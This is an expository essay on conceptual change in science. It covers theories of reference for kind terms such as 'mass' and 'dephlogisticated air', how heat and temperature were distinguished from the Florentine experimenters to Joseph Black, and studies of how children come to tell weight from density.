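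Putnam can partly reply that his formula says "same *liquid*", which leaves out ice and steam, and that he restricts his discussion of gold to solid gold. Kuhn agrees that a modern chemist can pick out what people called water in 1750, which was H₂O whose molecules are packed closely together and moving rapidly. But that takes two properties, being H₂O and being liquid, and if two are needed, three or four might be. The causal theory was supposed to spare us from deciding which of a thing's properties belong to it by definition, but chemists must still decide whether heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, is water.

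*Dubbing and Redubbing* also rejects Putnam's contrast between a kind's hidden essence and its superficial properties. XYZ, the substance in the lakes of Putnam's Twin Earth, has a long and complicated formula, so it would be too heavy to evaporate as water does. Travellers who found it behaving like water ought to report that something is badly wrong with chemistry. Likewise, if normal observers saw gold as blue in normal light, its atomic number would not be 79, because the theory that gives us the atomic number also lets physicists calculate the colour, at least in principle.

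Kuhn concluded that naming can happen again later in a word's history, because the standard examples that teachers use to introduce kind terms sometimes have to change. When Newtonians moved steady circular motion from the examples of force-free motion to those of forced motion, they also had to change their examples of weight and mass. Between such changes, Kuhn thought, kind terms refer as Kripke and Putnam describe, but a change in the whole system amounts to naming the kinds again.

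This conclusion is stronger for some words than for others. Kuhn concedes that in everyday speech "water" has behaved much like "gold", and that his argument applies only to scientists and philosophers. Someone asking for water to drink in 1750 wanted the same thing as someone asking for it now. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* accepts that a kind term can change its reference, but argues that those who think theory change involves this have not conclusively shown it. We probably have to decide each case separately.

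### Referring partly to two things

A later theory sometimes offers two good candidates for what an old word referred to. In Einstein's physics, a body has a rest mass, m₀, which does not depend on its speed, and a relativistic mass, m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that no fact decides which of the two Newtonian "mass" refers to, and that it refers partially to each. Philosophers call this partial denotation.

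A body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram moving at 0.6 of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1/√(1 − 0.36) = 1.25 kilograms. Its speed is about 180 million metres per second, so its momentum in Einstein's theory is about 225 million kilogram-metres per second. On Field's account, a Newtonian sentence is true if it is true on both readings of "mass", false if false on both, and otherwise neither.

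| Newtonian sentence | "Mass" as rest mass | "Mass" as relativistic mass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A body's mass is the same at every speed. | True: always 1 kg | False: 1 kg at rest, 1.25 kg at 0.6*c* |
| Momentum equals mass times velocity. | False: gives 180 million | True: gives 225 million |
| Of two bodies with the same velocity, the one with more mass needs a larger force to speed up at the same rate. | True | True |
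| Force always equals mass times acceleration. | False | False |

The last sentence is false on both readings. At this speed, it takes about 1.95 newtons to make the body speed up by 1 metre per second every second, but Newton's law predicts 1 newton if "mass" means rest mass and 1.25 newtons if it means relativistic mass.

Newtonians had no reason to choose between relativistic mass and rest mass, which differ by only about five billionths of a gram for a one-tonne car travelling at 30 metres per second. Vargas (2009), in *Implicaciones filosóficas del abandono del concepto del "masa relativística"*, notes that physicists seem to have since replaced relativistic mass with rest mass. This does not show that Newtonians were talking about rest mass all along, because they were just as committed to the equation that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. If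 a Newtonian had agreed to pay for goods by mass, and goods with a rest mass of 1 kilogram arrived at 0.6 of the speed of light, the agreement would not determine whether to pay for 1 kilogram or 1.25.

Field's account explains how a word can work well for centuries without a definite reference, and it lets us use modern terms to sort old sentences into true, false and undecided. It is less suited to a word whose users sometimes meant one thing and sometimes another.

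### One word, several ways of referring

Kitcher traces each particular use of a word back to what he calls an initiating event, in which someone either is in causal contact with a thing or decides to refer to whatever fits a description. A term's reference potential is the set of all the events that its users would accept as initiating events. Chemists first fixed the reference of "acid" by labelling samples. Later they could also fix it by description, as a compound that can supply hydrogen ions. If all these events pick out the same thing, nobody notices that there are several. Using the word therefore assumes a theory, because its users take for granted that the events all pick out the same thing.

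Kitcher thinks scientists try to follow three maxims when they use a term. They try to refer to what others refer to (conformity), to natural kinds (naturalism), and to what they can specify (clarity). These maxims can conflict. A chemist who offers a description may be ready to abandon it if it fails to pick out a natural kind, or may intend to keep it regardless. To find out which maxim governed a remark, we look for the best explanation of why the speaker made it. We should assume that the speaker's beliefs and desires were connected to the world in much the same way as ours, a rule called the principle of humanity, which Kitcher takes from the philosopher Richard Grandy.

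Joseph Priestley's term "dephlogisticated air" shows why we might need more than one answer to whether a single term keeps its reference. In 1774 Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas, now known to be oxygen, in which a candle burned with a remarkably strong flame. He judged it five or six times better than common air for breathing. According to the phlogiston theory, things stop burning when the surrounding air can absorb no more phlogiston. Priestley inferred that this gas contained none and could therefore absorb more than ordinary air.

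Suppose Priestley remarks that a candle burns brightly in dephlogisticated air. The best explanation of the remark traces it to the gas in his jar, so he is following naturalism and says something true about oxygen. Suppose he then explains that dephlogisticated air is what remains when the phlogiston has left ordinary air. He is now following clarity and refers to whatever fits that description, but nothing does. A colleague who has never seen the gas and follows conformity will refer to oxygen when relying on Priestley's first use of the term, and to nothing when relying on his second. Hao reports that Kitcher treated the case in much this way in 1993.

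Kitcher can therefore agree with Kuhn that no modern word matches "dephlogisticated air" in all its uses, while insisting that modern chemists can say what, if anything, each use referred to. A doctor acting on Priestley's advice could give patients the gas from his experiment whether or not his theory was right, but could not give them air with the phlogiston removed, because phlogiston does not exist.

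A term's reference potential can also change gradually. Suppose a community fixes a term's reference by events of types A and B, later by B and C, and later still by C and D. The term's first and last reference potentials share no type of event, although each stage overlaps with the next. This fits Peter Barker's view that incommensurability develops in small steps.

The philosopher Christina McLeish doubts that Kitcher can separate the uses that refer from the ones that don't. If we separate them by what we now know about oxygen, whether Priestley referred to anything depends on what people believe today, which goes against the principle of humanity. If we use only physical facts, such as what was in the jar, the qua problem returns, because the jar's contents belonged to many kinds. A third test is what Priestley would have said if someone had told him that there was no phlogiston, but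 McLeish doubts that this question has a definite answer, and sees no reason why the answer should settle what he actually referred to.

Part of this objection seems right. Many of Priestley's remarks must have both reported an experiment and explained it, and there may be no fact about which purpose was dominant. But other cases are clear, and Hao compares them to an example from Keith Donnellan. A guest at a party sees a man holding a martini glass and asks who the man drinking a martini is. The question is about that man even if his glass contains water. The chairman of a teetotallers' union, who has only heard that someone is drinking a martini, may ask the same question, but if the report is false, he is asking about nobody. Hao thinks Priestley used his term like the chairman before he isolated the gas and like the guest when he described his experiments. In between, his intention may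 have been unclear, or we may lack the evidence to know it.

### Combining causes and descriptions

Several philosophers now combine the two theories. In Stathis Psillos's version, a term refers to x if and only if x causes certain observed phenomena and fits a description of how it causes them. On this account, "phlogiston" doesn't refer to anything, because although something causes combustion, burning materials do not release a substance that plays the role chemists gave to phlogiston.

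It is hard to decide how much detail to put into D(x), because a detailed description is likely to be false of everything and a vague one fits too many things. Psillos relied on scientists to choose the right amount, and he argued that the luminiferous ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light, was really the electromagnetic field. Rivat disagrees, because James Clerk Maxwell's ether was a mechanical medium made of molecules and the field is not. If we drop these properties from the description, the rest could fit very different things, including a space-time filled with photons.

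Hao's solution is that a good description gives both the properties by which scientists detected the thing and instructions for producing the conditions in which they detected it. Early physicists were wrong to think that electrons always have a definite position and momentum. But in a cloud chamber, where particles leave visible tracks in vapour, the limits that quantum mechanics sets are too small to notice, and electrons behave as if they had both. Anyone who follows the old instructions for building a chamber will still detect electrons, just as anyone who repeats Priestley's experiment will still get oxygen. Once the description has fixed the term's reference, later speakers can forget the description. The same word can also acquire two references. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli used "neutron" for an undetected particle given off in radioactive decay, which physicists now call a neutrino, and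 in 1932 James Chadwick used it for the heavy neutral particle he had discovered.

The choice of properties remains a weakness. Hao counts Priestley's claim that the gas was better for breathing as part of the description, but not his claim that it could absorb more phlogiston from the lungs. This gives the right answer about oxygen, but it is hard to see how anyone in 1774 could have separated the two claims this way.

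Rivat asks how we can judge what a theory's terms refer to before its successor arrives. He proposes that a term refers only to things we can specify within the range of conditions where the theory is accurate. When Ernest Rutherford and his colleagues fired charged particles at thin metal foil, some bounced back at large angles, and Rutherford inferred that each atom has a small, heavy, charged centre. "Atomic nucleus" referred to that centre but not to the individual neutrons inside, which his experiments could not reveal.

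For some theories, physicists can estimate the limits in advance. Rivat writes Newton's law of gravity with correction terms:

F = (GMm/r²)(1 + b₁r₀/r + b₂(r₀/r)² + …)

Here r₀ is a short distance at which the law is expected to break down, and the numbers b₁, b₂ and so on represent the effects of unknown physics. If b₁ is about 1, the first correction is one part in a thousand when r is a thousand times r₀, and one part in a million when r is a million times r₀. The details of the unknown physics hardly matter at large distances, so "gravity" can keep referring to a relation between massive bodies whatever the next theory is.

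The phlogiston chemists partly pass Rivat's test. They had good evidence that burning involves an exchange of something, so they could have referred to it as a "principle of combustion" while leaving open whether materials gave it off or took it in. They had no independent evidence that materials gave it off, or that it was lighter than air. Hao points out that the test does not establish a reference for Priestley's term "dephlogisticated air", because the theory behind it was wrong everywhere, not just outside some range.

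If Rivat is right, a purpose can survive a change of theory as long as it concerns only the conditions in which the old theory worked. An engineer's rule about a bridge's maximum load did not need rewriting after Einstein. But a rule telling metalworkers to stop phlogiston escaping from their furnaces would have had to be replaced, even though they could still have weighed the metal before and after heating it and found the same gain.

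## How did heat and temperature become two concepts?

A bathtub of warm water has a lower temperature than a cup of boiling tea, but it can melt far more ice. Temperature is an intensive quantity, so it doesn't depend on how much water there is. Heat is extensive, so two cups of water hold twice as much of it as one cup at the same temperature. Mixing a cup of water at 80 °F with a cup at 100 °F adds their heat but averages their temperatures, giving two cups at 90 °F.

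In 1935 the historians McKie and Heathcote claimed that nobody had distinguished heat from temperature before Joseph Black, a Scottish chemist who worked on the subject in Glasgow from 1756 to 1766. Kuhn later repeated the claim in a single line. Carey (2022), in *Becoming a Cognitive Scientist*, recalls asking him how he knew, and how anyone could think with a concept that combined the two. Kuhn said he didn't know, that she would have to do the history herself, and that the answer lay in a seventeenth-century book of experiments from Florence. Carey took this up with Marianne Wiser, who had recently moved from physics to cognitive science and led the project. They published *When Heat and Temperature Were One* in 1983.

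### What the Florentine experimenters measured

The Accademia del Cimento, a small group of experimenters, met in Florence from 1657 to 1667. Its patrons, Prince Leopold de' Medici and his brother the Grand Duke Ferdinand II, also took part in the experiments. According to Fenby's *Heat* (1987), Ferdinand invented the sealed glass thermometer. The group studied how solids expand when heated, how water expands when it freezes, and how lukewarm water boils in a vacuum. They believed heat was a substance, and they weighed hot and cold objects to see whether it had weight. They thought cold was another substance. Museo Galileo's *An experiment by the Accademia del Cimento* describes a session in which they tested whether a mirror reflects the cold of ice as it reflects the heat of embers.

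The Experimenters, as they called themselves, explained all these effects in the same way. They thought a source gave off heat or cold, which entered another body and made it expand, contract, melt, boil or freeze. Wiser and Carey at first took "degree of heat" to mean the temperature of the body that was changing, but then the book's tables made no sense. On about the thirtieth reading, Wiser noticed that the thermometer was not in that body. The Experimenters were measuring the strength of the source, and they often judged it by how fast the thermometer's reading changed. That speed depends on more than temperature, since a thermometer rises faster in hot water than in equally hot air because water passes heat to it more quickly.

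The Experimenters used "degree of heat" to mean both how hot a source was and how much it could affect other things. Carey reports that they never measured the two separately or asked how they were related, and that they used the phrase sometimes for temperature and sometimes for an amount of heat.

Fenby describes some measurements from 1667 that the Experimenters left out of their book. To find "the degree of heat that keeps tin melted", they poured melted tin into water and measured how much the water warmed. They wanted to know how hot the tin was, but this looks like a measurement of an amount of heat, and Fenby counts it among the earliest he knows of. Twice as much tin would have warmed the water about twice as much without being any hotter, so unless they allowed for the amounts of tin and water, the experiment fits Wiser and Carey's account well. The account fits less well with the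 Experimenters' remark that a thermometer in sunlight stops rising because "it is getting just as much heat as is escaping", since at least once, then, they described heat as flowing in amounts while the reading stayed the same.

### Why thermometers were not enough

Thermometers helped people distinguish temperature from how warm things feel. In 1615 Galileo's friend Sagredo used an early one to show that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, although it feels colder. In 1710 an experimenter blew air at a thermometer with a bellows, and the reading stayed the same, although moving air feels cooler on the skin. *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change* (Norsen, 2010) argues that people formed the concept of temperature by working through puzzles like these.

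Distinguishing temperature from heat was harder, because a thermometer's reading could represent either an intensity or an amount, and the Florentine scales did not help. Carey says the group had some thermometers with 100 degrees and others with 400, and tied neither type to fixed points such as the freezing and boiling of water. According to Museo Galileo's *Thermometric scales of the Accademia del Cimento*, however, the makers did use melting ice as a lower reference point, but they set the top of the scale by how far the alcohol rose in the summer sun.

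Better thermometers did not separate the two concepts either. By the 1720s Daniel Fahrenheit was selling reliable mercury thermometers, which anyone could use to confirm that gold, air and feathers left in the same room eventually give the same reading. The Dutch professors Herman Boerhaave and Pieter van Musschenbroek concluded that a cubic foot of each must contain the same amount of heat. Black objected that they had confused the amount of heat in a body with its "strength or intensity".

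In a letter to Carey, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1983) asked how the Experimenters could have stayed confused for so long. Everyone knows that a little cold water hardly cools a large pot of hot water, and he thought nobody could make sense of this without both an extensive and an intensive quantity. Wiser and Carey had written that the distinction did not matter when people mixed a substance only with itself. They were partly right. Three cups of water at 100 °F and one at 80 °F give a mixture at 95 °F, which we can work out by averaging the readings over the four cups, without mentioning heat. But we still have to count the cups, as McCarthy said. A better answer to his question may be that the Experimenters mostly studied what a source does to another body, and mixing experiments became common only in the eighteenth century.

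### How Black separated them

Black began with the fact that had misled Boerhaave, that bodies in contact exchange heat until a thermometer gives the same reading in all of them. He called this the equilibrium of heat. We can tell from thermometer readings whether heat will pass from one body to another, but not how much heat either contains.

His next step, in 1760, came from an experiment that Fahrenheit had done at Boerhaave's request. In Black's version, someone mixes water at 100 degrees with an equal volume of mercury at 150. If the mercury were water, the mixture would reach 125 degrees, but it reaches only 120. The mercury cools by 30 degrees and the water warms by 20, although the water gains the same heat that the mercury loses. The same amount of heat therefore changes the temperature of mercury one and a half times as much as that of an equal volume of water. Black said that mercury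 has less "capacity" for heat. In modern notation, Q = mcΔT, where Q is the heat a body gains, m its mass, c its capacity per unit of mass and ΔT its rise in temperature.

Black's contemporaries also believed that ice at its melting point needs only a tiny amount of heat to turn into water. Black pointed out that snow takes weeks to melt in spring, whereas if they were right, it would all melt at once and cause terrible floods. To measure the heat involved, he hung equal masses of ice and ice-cold water in a warm room. In Fenby's figures, the water warmed by 14 °F an hour and the ice took ten hours to melt, so it had absorbed enough heat to warm the same mass of water by 140 °F. Black called this latent heat, because it does not show on a thermometer. His average result was within about two per cent of the modern value.

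He also put ice into an equal mass of water at 176 °F (80 °C). Suppose there are 100 grams of each and the ice is at 0 °C. The result is 200 grams of water at about 0 °C, whereas using water at 0 °C instead of ice would have given a mixture at 40 °C. One calorie of heat warms a gram of water by 1 °C, so the hot water gives up 100 × 80 = 8,000 calories as it cools to 0 °C. Melting a gram of ice takes about 80 calories, so melting 100 grams uses all 8,000 and leaves none to warm the water.

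A single notion of "degree of heat" can't describe this result. The ice and the ice-cold water have the same mass and the same thermometer reading, so they should cool the hot water equally, but the mixture with ice ends up 40 degrees colder. Either ice contains less heat than water at the same reading, in which case the reading doesn't measure how much heat a thing contains, or they contain the same amount and 8,000 calories have disappeared.

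Fahrenheit had noticed that still water can stay liquid several degrees below its freezing point, and that when someone shakes it, part of it freezes and the temperature jumps to 32 °F. Black explained that the freezing water releases its latent heat, which raises the temperature even though no heat has entered from outside.

*On differentiation* (Smith, Carey and Wiser, 1985) credits Black with distinguishing heat from temperature because he gave them different roles. He used temperature to explain when water freezes or boils, used heat to explain how long snow takes to melt, and stated laws connecting the two. His concept of heat was still not quite the modern one. Fenby notes that scientists of the time treated heat as something bodies store and that is never lost, and that much of their writing sounds modern if we replace "heat" with "energy".

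### A split or a refinement?

Black's experiments show that heat and temperature must be distinguished, but not that his predecessors had a single concept covering both. Carey considers two other explanations. Black's predecessors may have had a concept of temperature but none of heat. Or they may have had both concepts and falsely believed that the same amount of heat always warms a given mass by the same number of degrees, in which case Black corrected a belief rather than splitting a concept.

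The history of the word "temperature" suggests a slow refinement. The word originally meant a mixture. Pliny used the Latin *temperatura* for the blend of metals in a statue, and a 1533 English translation of Erasmus refers to the "temperature" of authority and obedience. The temperature of the air was its balance of qualities such as hot and cold. The invention of the thermometer did little to change this. In 1686 Robert Boyle still wrote that a liquid varies its temperature "as to Cold and Heat", and newspapers in the 1750s reported that the liquid in the thermometer had risen thirty degrees, not that the temperature had. But in 1756 the French physicist Jean-Antoine Nollet wrote of a "temperature of 12 degrees", and by the 1780s the *Pennsylvania Gazette* was advising cheesemakers on the right temperature for adding rennet.

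People could have had the concept of temperature without a separate word for it, so the word's history doesn't settle what they thought. But it shows that it's risky to read "degree of heat" as "temperature", as Wiser and Carey did at first.

Scientists also came to treat temperature as a quantity. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) argues that before Black's work, thermometers could only rank things from colder to hotter. To treat temperature as a quantity, we need to know that the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. Eighteenth-century experimenters checked this by mixing equal volumes of hot and cold water and seeing whether the thermometer showed the midpoint of their temperatures. The check assumes that the cold water gains as much heat as the hot water loses, so it relies on a concept of heat as an amount.

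Norsen argues that temperature has remained the same concept since then, through two large changes in theory. Nineteenth-century physicists came to explain temperature by the motion of molecules. In a simple gas, the average energy of motion of a molecule is (3/2)*kT*, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant. Ludwig Boltzmann's work on entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements a body could be in, later allowed a more general definition, 1/*T* = Δ*S*/Δ*E*. Here Δ*S* is the entropy a body gains when it absorbs a small amount of energy Δ*E* at constant volume. Under both definitions, bodies that exchange energy freely end up at the same temperature, as Black had found.

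Norsen's conclusion depends partly on a theory of concepts, influenced by Ayn Rand, in which a new definition does not by itself change a concept's meaning. Kripke and Putnam held a similar view of kind terms. Readers who reject the theory can still accept that the later definitions largely preserved what thermometers had been measuring. Norsen's conclusion doesn't conflict with Wiser and Carey's account, because he thinks people probably had to distinguish temperature from heat before they could fully form the concept of temperature, and he dates the end of that process to Black.

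Wiser and Carey found that the Experimenters used a single notion for both heat and temperature within the same theory. We can judge this only from how the Experimenters reasoned. If their notebooks showed them correcting for the amounts of tin and water, they probably had both concepts. They would also have needed both to say that equal amounts of heat always cause equal rises in temperature. If they had only a concept of temperature, they would not have used "degree of heat" for amounts as well. Smith and colleagues, following Kuhn, add that such a notion need not be vague or confused. It can work consistently within its theory and fail only when people apply it to certain new cases.

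The academy's members disagreed with one another. Boschiero's *Natural philosophical contention inside the Accademia del Cimento* uses their unpublished letters to argue that they designed experiments to support their own views about nature. So their book might use "degree of heat" in two ways because its contributors meant different things by it.

The change from the Experimenters to Black still seems best described as one concept splitting into two. But Boerhaave and Musschenbroek already spoke of the amount of heat in a cubic foot, and wrongly thought that a thermometer showed it. This looks more like two concepts and a false belief. If so, the separation was partly complete before Black began.

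McCarthy was interested in the case because he thought that all concepts outside mathematics are somewhat confused, and that intelligent programs would have to use such concepts and repair them. His own example was a law against attempting to bribe a public official. Suppose courts apply it for twenty years without difficulty. Then one defendant argues that he didn't know the man was an official. Another offered money to a commissioner whose term had just expired. A third advertised a reward for any official who would fix his drunk-driving conviction, and the prosecution can't show that any official was able to. Nobody had needed to decide before whether the law covered such cases. Unlike Black, who could find out by experiment how heat and temperature behave, a court can't use an experiment to decide which of these people to punish.

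### How children and students confuse them

Children start with ideas rather like the Experimenters'. *Family Conversations About Heat and Temperature* (Luce and Callanan, 2020) reviews interviews in which children under six seemed to think of heat and cold as two substances that objects contain and can accumulate. Many students still find the scientific concepts difficult in high school.

The psychologist Michelene Chi and her colleagues think students struggle mainly because they put heat in the wrong basic category, treating it as a substance when it is a process. In one study, they asked 14- and 15-year-olds and trained physicists to predict the temperature of hot coffee after twenty minutes in a sealed Styrofoam cup and a sealed ceramic mug. The students more often said that heat was trapped or moved from one thing to another, while the physicists more often described a transfer of energy,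 including the excitation of molecules. Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, replied that physicists also find it useful to think of energy as something that flows. Textbooks also say that a system "absorbs" heat.

The history is also evidence against the substance view being the main cause of the confusion. Fenby reports that Black leaned towards viewing heat as a substance but still distinguished it from temperature. Thinking of heat as a fluid may even have helped, because a fluid can have both a total amount and a concentration.

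Chi and James Slotta suggested that everyday language encourages children to think of heat as a substance, as when someone says that an open door is "letting out all of the heat". Luce and Callanan tested part of this idea by studying what parents said to children aged two to six, both in recorded conversations and while reading books together. When parents used the word "heat", they often implied that it was a substance, and they never described it as the combined effect of many interacting molecules. But they rarely used the word, and mostly talked about things being hot or cold. The research did not measure what the children believed, so it can't show that the language misled them. A word that children seldom hear is also unlikely to be the main reason they think of heat as a substance.

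Older students often contradict themselves. In one study, 13- and 14-year-olds might say that metal and glass objects in an oven would be at the same temperature, and later say that the metal would be hotter because it conducts heat well. Some psychologists think such students are moving from one coherent theory to another. diSessa thinks they never had a single theory, and put together each answer from separate pieces of experience. Luce and Callanan point out that both views can explain the same contradictions, which makes it hard to test one against the other.

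In *Is heat hot?*, Wiser and Amin (2001) told four 13- and 14-year-olds that "heat" has two meanings: everyday heat can be a substance that moves, while scientific heat is a transfer of energy. Afterwards the students tended to explain problems in terms of the energy of molecules, and the interviewer could ask which kind of heat they meant. Four students are too few to show how well the method works in general, but these students learned the scientific concept without having to give up the everyday one.

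## How do children come to tell weight from density?

Weight is related to density much as heat is related to temperature. Density is the amount of mass in a given volume, so two identical steel blocks weigh twice as much as one but are no denser. A log weighs more than a steel nail but is less dense. In 1985, Smith and colleagues asked whether young children have a single concept that covers both weight and density, using the history of the concept of heat as a model.

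### One concept, two or none?

The Swiss psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder found that children make mistakes about weight. Some thought that popcorn gets heavier when it pops because it gets bigger. When asked to make a clay ball as heavy as a wax ball, many made it the same size. These children may have had no concept of weight and judged by size instead, they may have had separate concepts of weight and size and believed that bigger things are always heavier, or they may have had one concept that combined the two. Piaget and Inhelder sometimes described a single "global quantity" and sometimes a belief that weight is proportional to size. These descriptions are incompatible, because nobody can believe that two quantities are proportional without having a concept of each.

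Smith and colleagues proposed a test based on how a child uses the two parts of the supposed single concept of weight and density, *heavy* and *heavy for its size*. A child with an undifferentiated concept never reserves each part for a different kind of question. Both parts sometimes affect the child's answers to the same question, which looks like confusion to an adult. The child also has no separate generalisations about each part and no belief about how they are related. By contrast, a child with no concept of density should never allow for size when comparing how heavy two materials are, even when the task encourages it.

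A child can think *heavy for its size* without noticing that this is a different property from weight, because we always judge heaviness against some standard. A telephone can be heavy for a telephone, and a suitcase can be heavy for a child but light for an adult. To a child, "heavy for its size" may be just one more such comparison. Smith and colleagues credit children with a concept of density once they realise that comparing materials requires a different sense of "heavy" from comparing objects. Piaget and Inhelder had set a stricter test, that the child must explain density by how tightly particles are packed. Smith and colleagues point out that scientists had a concept of density long before they accepted atoms.

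The test requires, among other things, that the child never use the parts separately. No experimenter can check every situation, so the researchers gave the same children many different tasks.

### Children separate size from weight early

The 78 children came from a private day school and three nursery schools in Massachusetts. Eighteen were aged 3, 18 were 4, 18 were 5, 12 were 6 or 7, and 12 were 8 or 9.

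Smith and colleagues first checked whether the children confused weight with size. Each child held a series of cubes and predicted which would fit inside a box and which would make a foam-rubber bridge collapse. Some cubes were small and heavy, such as a 440-gram steel one, and others were large and light, such as a 42-gram Styrofoam one. A child with one concept for both size and weight should make the most mistakes on these cubes.

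The children made only 11 mistakes in 624 predictions about the box. They found the bridge harder, but they did slightly better on the cubes whose size and weight conflicted (10% errors) than on the others (14%). Most of the mistakes involved two cubes near the borderline between those that collapsed the bridge and those that didn't. So even the 3-year-olds had separate concepts of size and weight.

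Many of the same children still made Piaget and Inhelder's mistake. When they had to choose a piece of aluminium that weighed the same as a piece of steel, those under 8 often chose one of the same size. But they did not really think that size determines weight. When the experimenter showed them a large ball of wax and a smaller ball of clay and asked whether one was heavier, 78% wanted to lift the balls before answering, and only 13% predicted the answer from size. They had two concepts and a belief that size is a rough guide to weight, and they relied on that belief when they could not check.

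### Sorting steel from aluminium

For the main density task, the experimenters taught the children to tell steel from aluminium by weight, using pairs of pieces of the same size. Some pieces were bare and the rest were covered in yellow paper. Each child then sorted ten new covered blocks, one at a time, into a "steel family" and an "aluminium family". Steel is nearly three times as dense as aluminium, but the two smallest steel blocks (72 and 148 grams) weighed less than the two largest aluminium blocks (263 and 300 grams). A child who sorted by weight alone would misplace at least two of these four, whatever cutoff the child used between heavy and light.

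In the forced-choice task, the child held one of the small steel blocks and one of the large aluminium blocks, and said which was steel. The task used two such pairs, and the aluminium block was heavier in both. In the verbal task, the child compared uncovered cylinders of wood, aluminium and brass, and said whether one was "made of a heavier kind of stuff".

The researchers classified each child's answers as based on weight, density, or a mixture in which the child allowed for size on some blocks but not others. The table shows the percentage of children at each age who fitted each pattern, excluding the few who fitted none.

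| Age | Sorting: weight | Sorting: mixed | Sorting: density | Forced choice: weight | Forced choice: mixed | Forced choice: density | Verbal: all correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 61 | 6 | 11 | 83 | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| 4 | 61 | 33 | 0 | 89 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 28 | 50 | 22 | 67 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| 6–7 | 0 | 58 | 42 | 58 | 8 | 33 | 33 |
| 8–9 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 17 | 50 | 33 | 75 |

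The general trend is clear, but the groups are small. In each of the two oldest groups, one child makes up about 8% of the total. Three of the 3-year-olds answered every verbal question correctly, while none of the 5-year-olds did. These three may just have recognised the materials, since the cylinders were uncovered.

Smith and colleagues then looked at each child's answers across all three tasks. They judged that 15 of the 18 five-year-olds had an undifferentiated concept, as did 9 of the 12 children aged six or seven. Only 4 of the 12 oldest children did, and the other 8 had a distinct concept of density. Half of the three- and four-year-olds gave no sign of using *heavy for its size*.

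They inferred an unexpected order of development from this. Children in this study seem to start with a concept of weight alone, add *heavy for its size* to it at about 5, and separate weight from density a few years later. In traditional accounts, children start with an undifferentiated concept that later divides. The data only partly fit the new order, because the other half of the 3- and 4-year-olds already counted as having an undifferentiated concept. The ages are averages, and some children may never go through a stage with weight alone.

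### Why the same child succeeds and fails

Weight errors were almost twice as common in the forced-choice task as in sorting, although the difficult blocks were the same four. Smith and colleagues suggest that this is because holding a block in each hand draws attention to which is heavier, and because the reasoning is harder. The largest aluminium block weighed about four times as much as the smallest steel one but was twelve times as big. To get such a pair right, a child has to see that the aluminium block is heavier, but not by enough to match its greater size.

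A child could sort the blocks without comparing ones of very different sizes. The smallest steel block weighed 72 grams, and an aluminium block of about the same size weighed 21, so a child who had just held the aluminium one would notice that the steel one was surprisingly heavy.

The researchers could test this explanation because each child received the blocks in a known order. When children with mixed answers sorted a difficult block correctly, they had last held a block of similar size but the other material an average of 1.8 blocks earlier. When they sorted one incorrectly, the average was 3.1. For children who sorted purely by weight, the two averages were almost the same (2.4 and 2.5). This is good evidence that the mixed answers were more than guesses. These children sometimes judged heaviness for size, but whether they did depended on which blocks they had just held.

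If weight and density form a single concept, density should also affect judgements of weight. The evidence for this is weaker. When the experimenters asked which of two cylinders was heavier, some children chose the smaller, denser one although it weighed less. Eleven children showed this influence of density, including only eight of the 46 who counted as undifferentiated in the density tasks. Smith and colleagues reply that nothing in the weight task brought *heavy for its size* to mind. They note that seven of those eight had done a density task earlier in the same session and had sometimes judged heaviness for size in it.

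Such a concept also affects what a child's promises cover. If a 5-year-old agrees to give a friend all the heavy blocks, the child might hand over a small steel block after holding a lighter one of the same size, but keep it after comparing it with a larger, heavier block of aluminium. The child could be sincere both times and not notice that the promise had changed.

### What young children think materials are

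Smith and colleagues argue that children cannot easily separate density from weight until they change their ideas about materials. They interviewed 32 of the children about what things are made of. Even the 4-year-olds knew that a paper cup cut into pieces is no longer a cup but is still paper. But many of the younger children took "made of" to mean "constructed from". When asked what shadows are made of, one child said "they are made of you and the sun".

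For these children, weight was mainly how heavy a thing feels. Three-quarters of the 4- to 6-year-olds who answered questions about weight said a piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing at all. Many said the same about a grain of rice. They also said that adding one grain to a pile would not make the pile heavier, though they agreed that adding many grains would. Three-quarters of the 8- and 9-year-olds said the Styrofoam weighed a tiny bit, because "everything has to weigh something".

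The experimenters also showed the children equal-sized blocks of clay and playdough, and let them feel that the clay was heavier. They then halved both blocks repeatedly. Many 5- to 7-year-olds said the clay was still heavier after several cuts, but that the two weighed the same once the pieces were tiny. Half of the oldest children said the clay would always weigh more, however small the pieces.

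These answers help explain why a young child sees no need for a concept of density. When such a child says that steel is heavy, the child is generalising about steel objects, much like saying that tables are heavy. A child who thinks of steel as present at every point of an object can see that small and large pieces share a property that does not depend on their weight.

The study tested each child at only one age, so it can't show whether the new idea of matter came first and caused children to separate weight from density. Smith and colleagues found that the changes did not all happen at the same time in an individual child, and they say they have no theory of the mechanism.

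Johnson and Carey count weight and density among the differentiations in which the original concept has no role afterwards. A sceptic could reply that the 3-year-olds already had the concept of weight and that older children just added density to it, which would make the change much more like enrichment. The strongest evidence against the sceptic comes from the Styrofoam and the rice. If weight is how heavy a thing feels, then a single grain of rice has none, but a pile of rice can have some. The older children's concept excludes this, so children seem to have changed their concept of weight as well as adding density.

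### Do the tasks create the confusion?

In *Situated Naïve Physics* (2010), Kloos, Fisher and Van Orden challenged the idea that children's mistakes reveal a stable concept. They think an answer results from the task and the child's past experience acting together, and that we can't separate what the child knows from the situation that produced the answer. If an experimenter hands a child two objects and the less dense one is heavier, the child responds to the difference in weight because it stands out.

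The evidence conflicts on whether young children confuse density with weight. In a 1993 study by the psychologist Amy Kohn, preschoolers reportedly judged better than chance whether cubes would float or sink, although they never saw any cube in water. Floating depends on density, so the children seemed to respond to density itself. Kloos (2008), in *Will It Float?*, points out that Kohn's cubes varied in weight and volume by many small steps but in density by a few large ones. Density was the only property that divided the cubes clearly into two groups, and the children never compared two cubes side by side.

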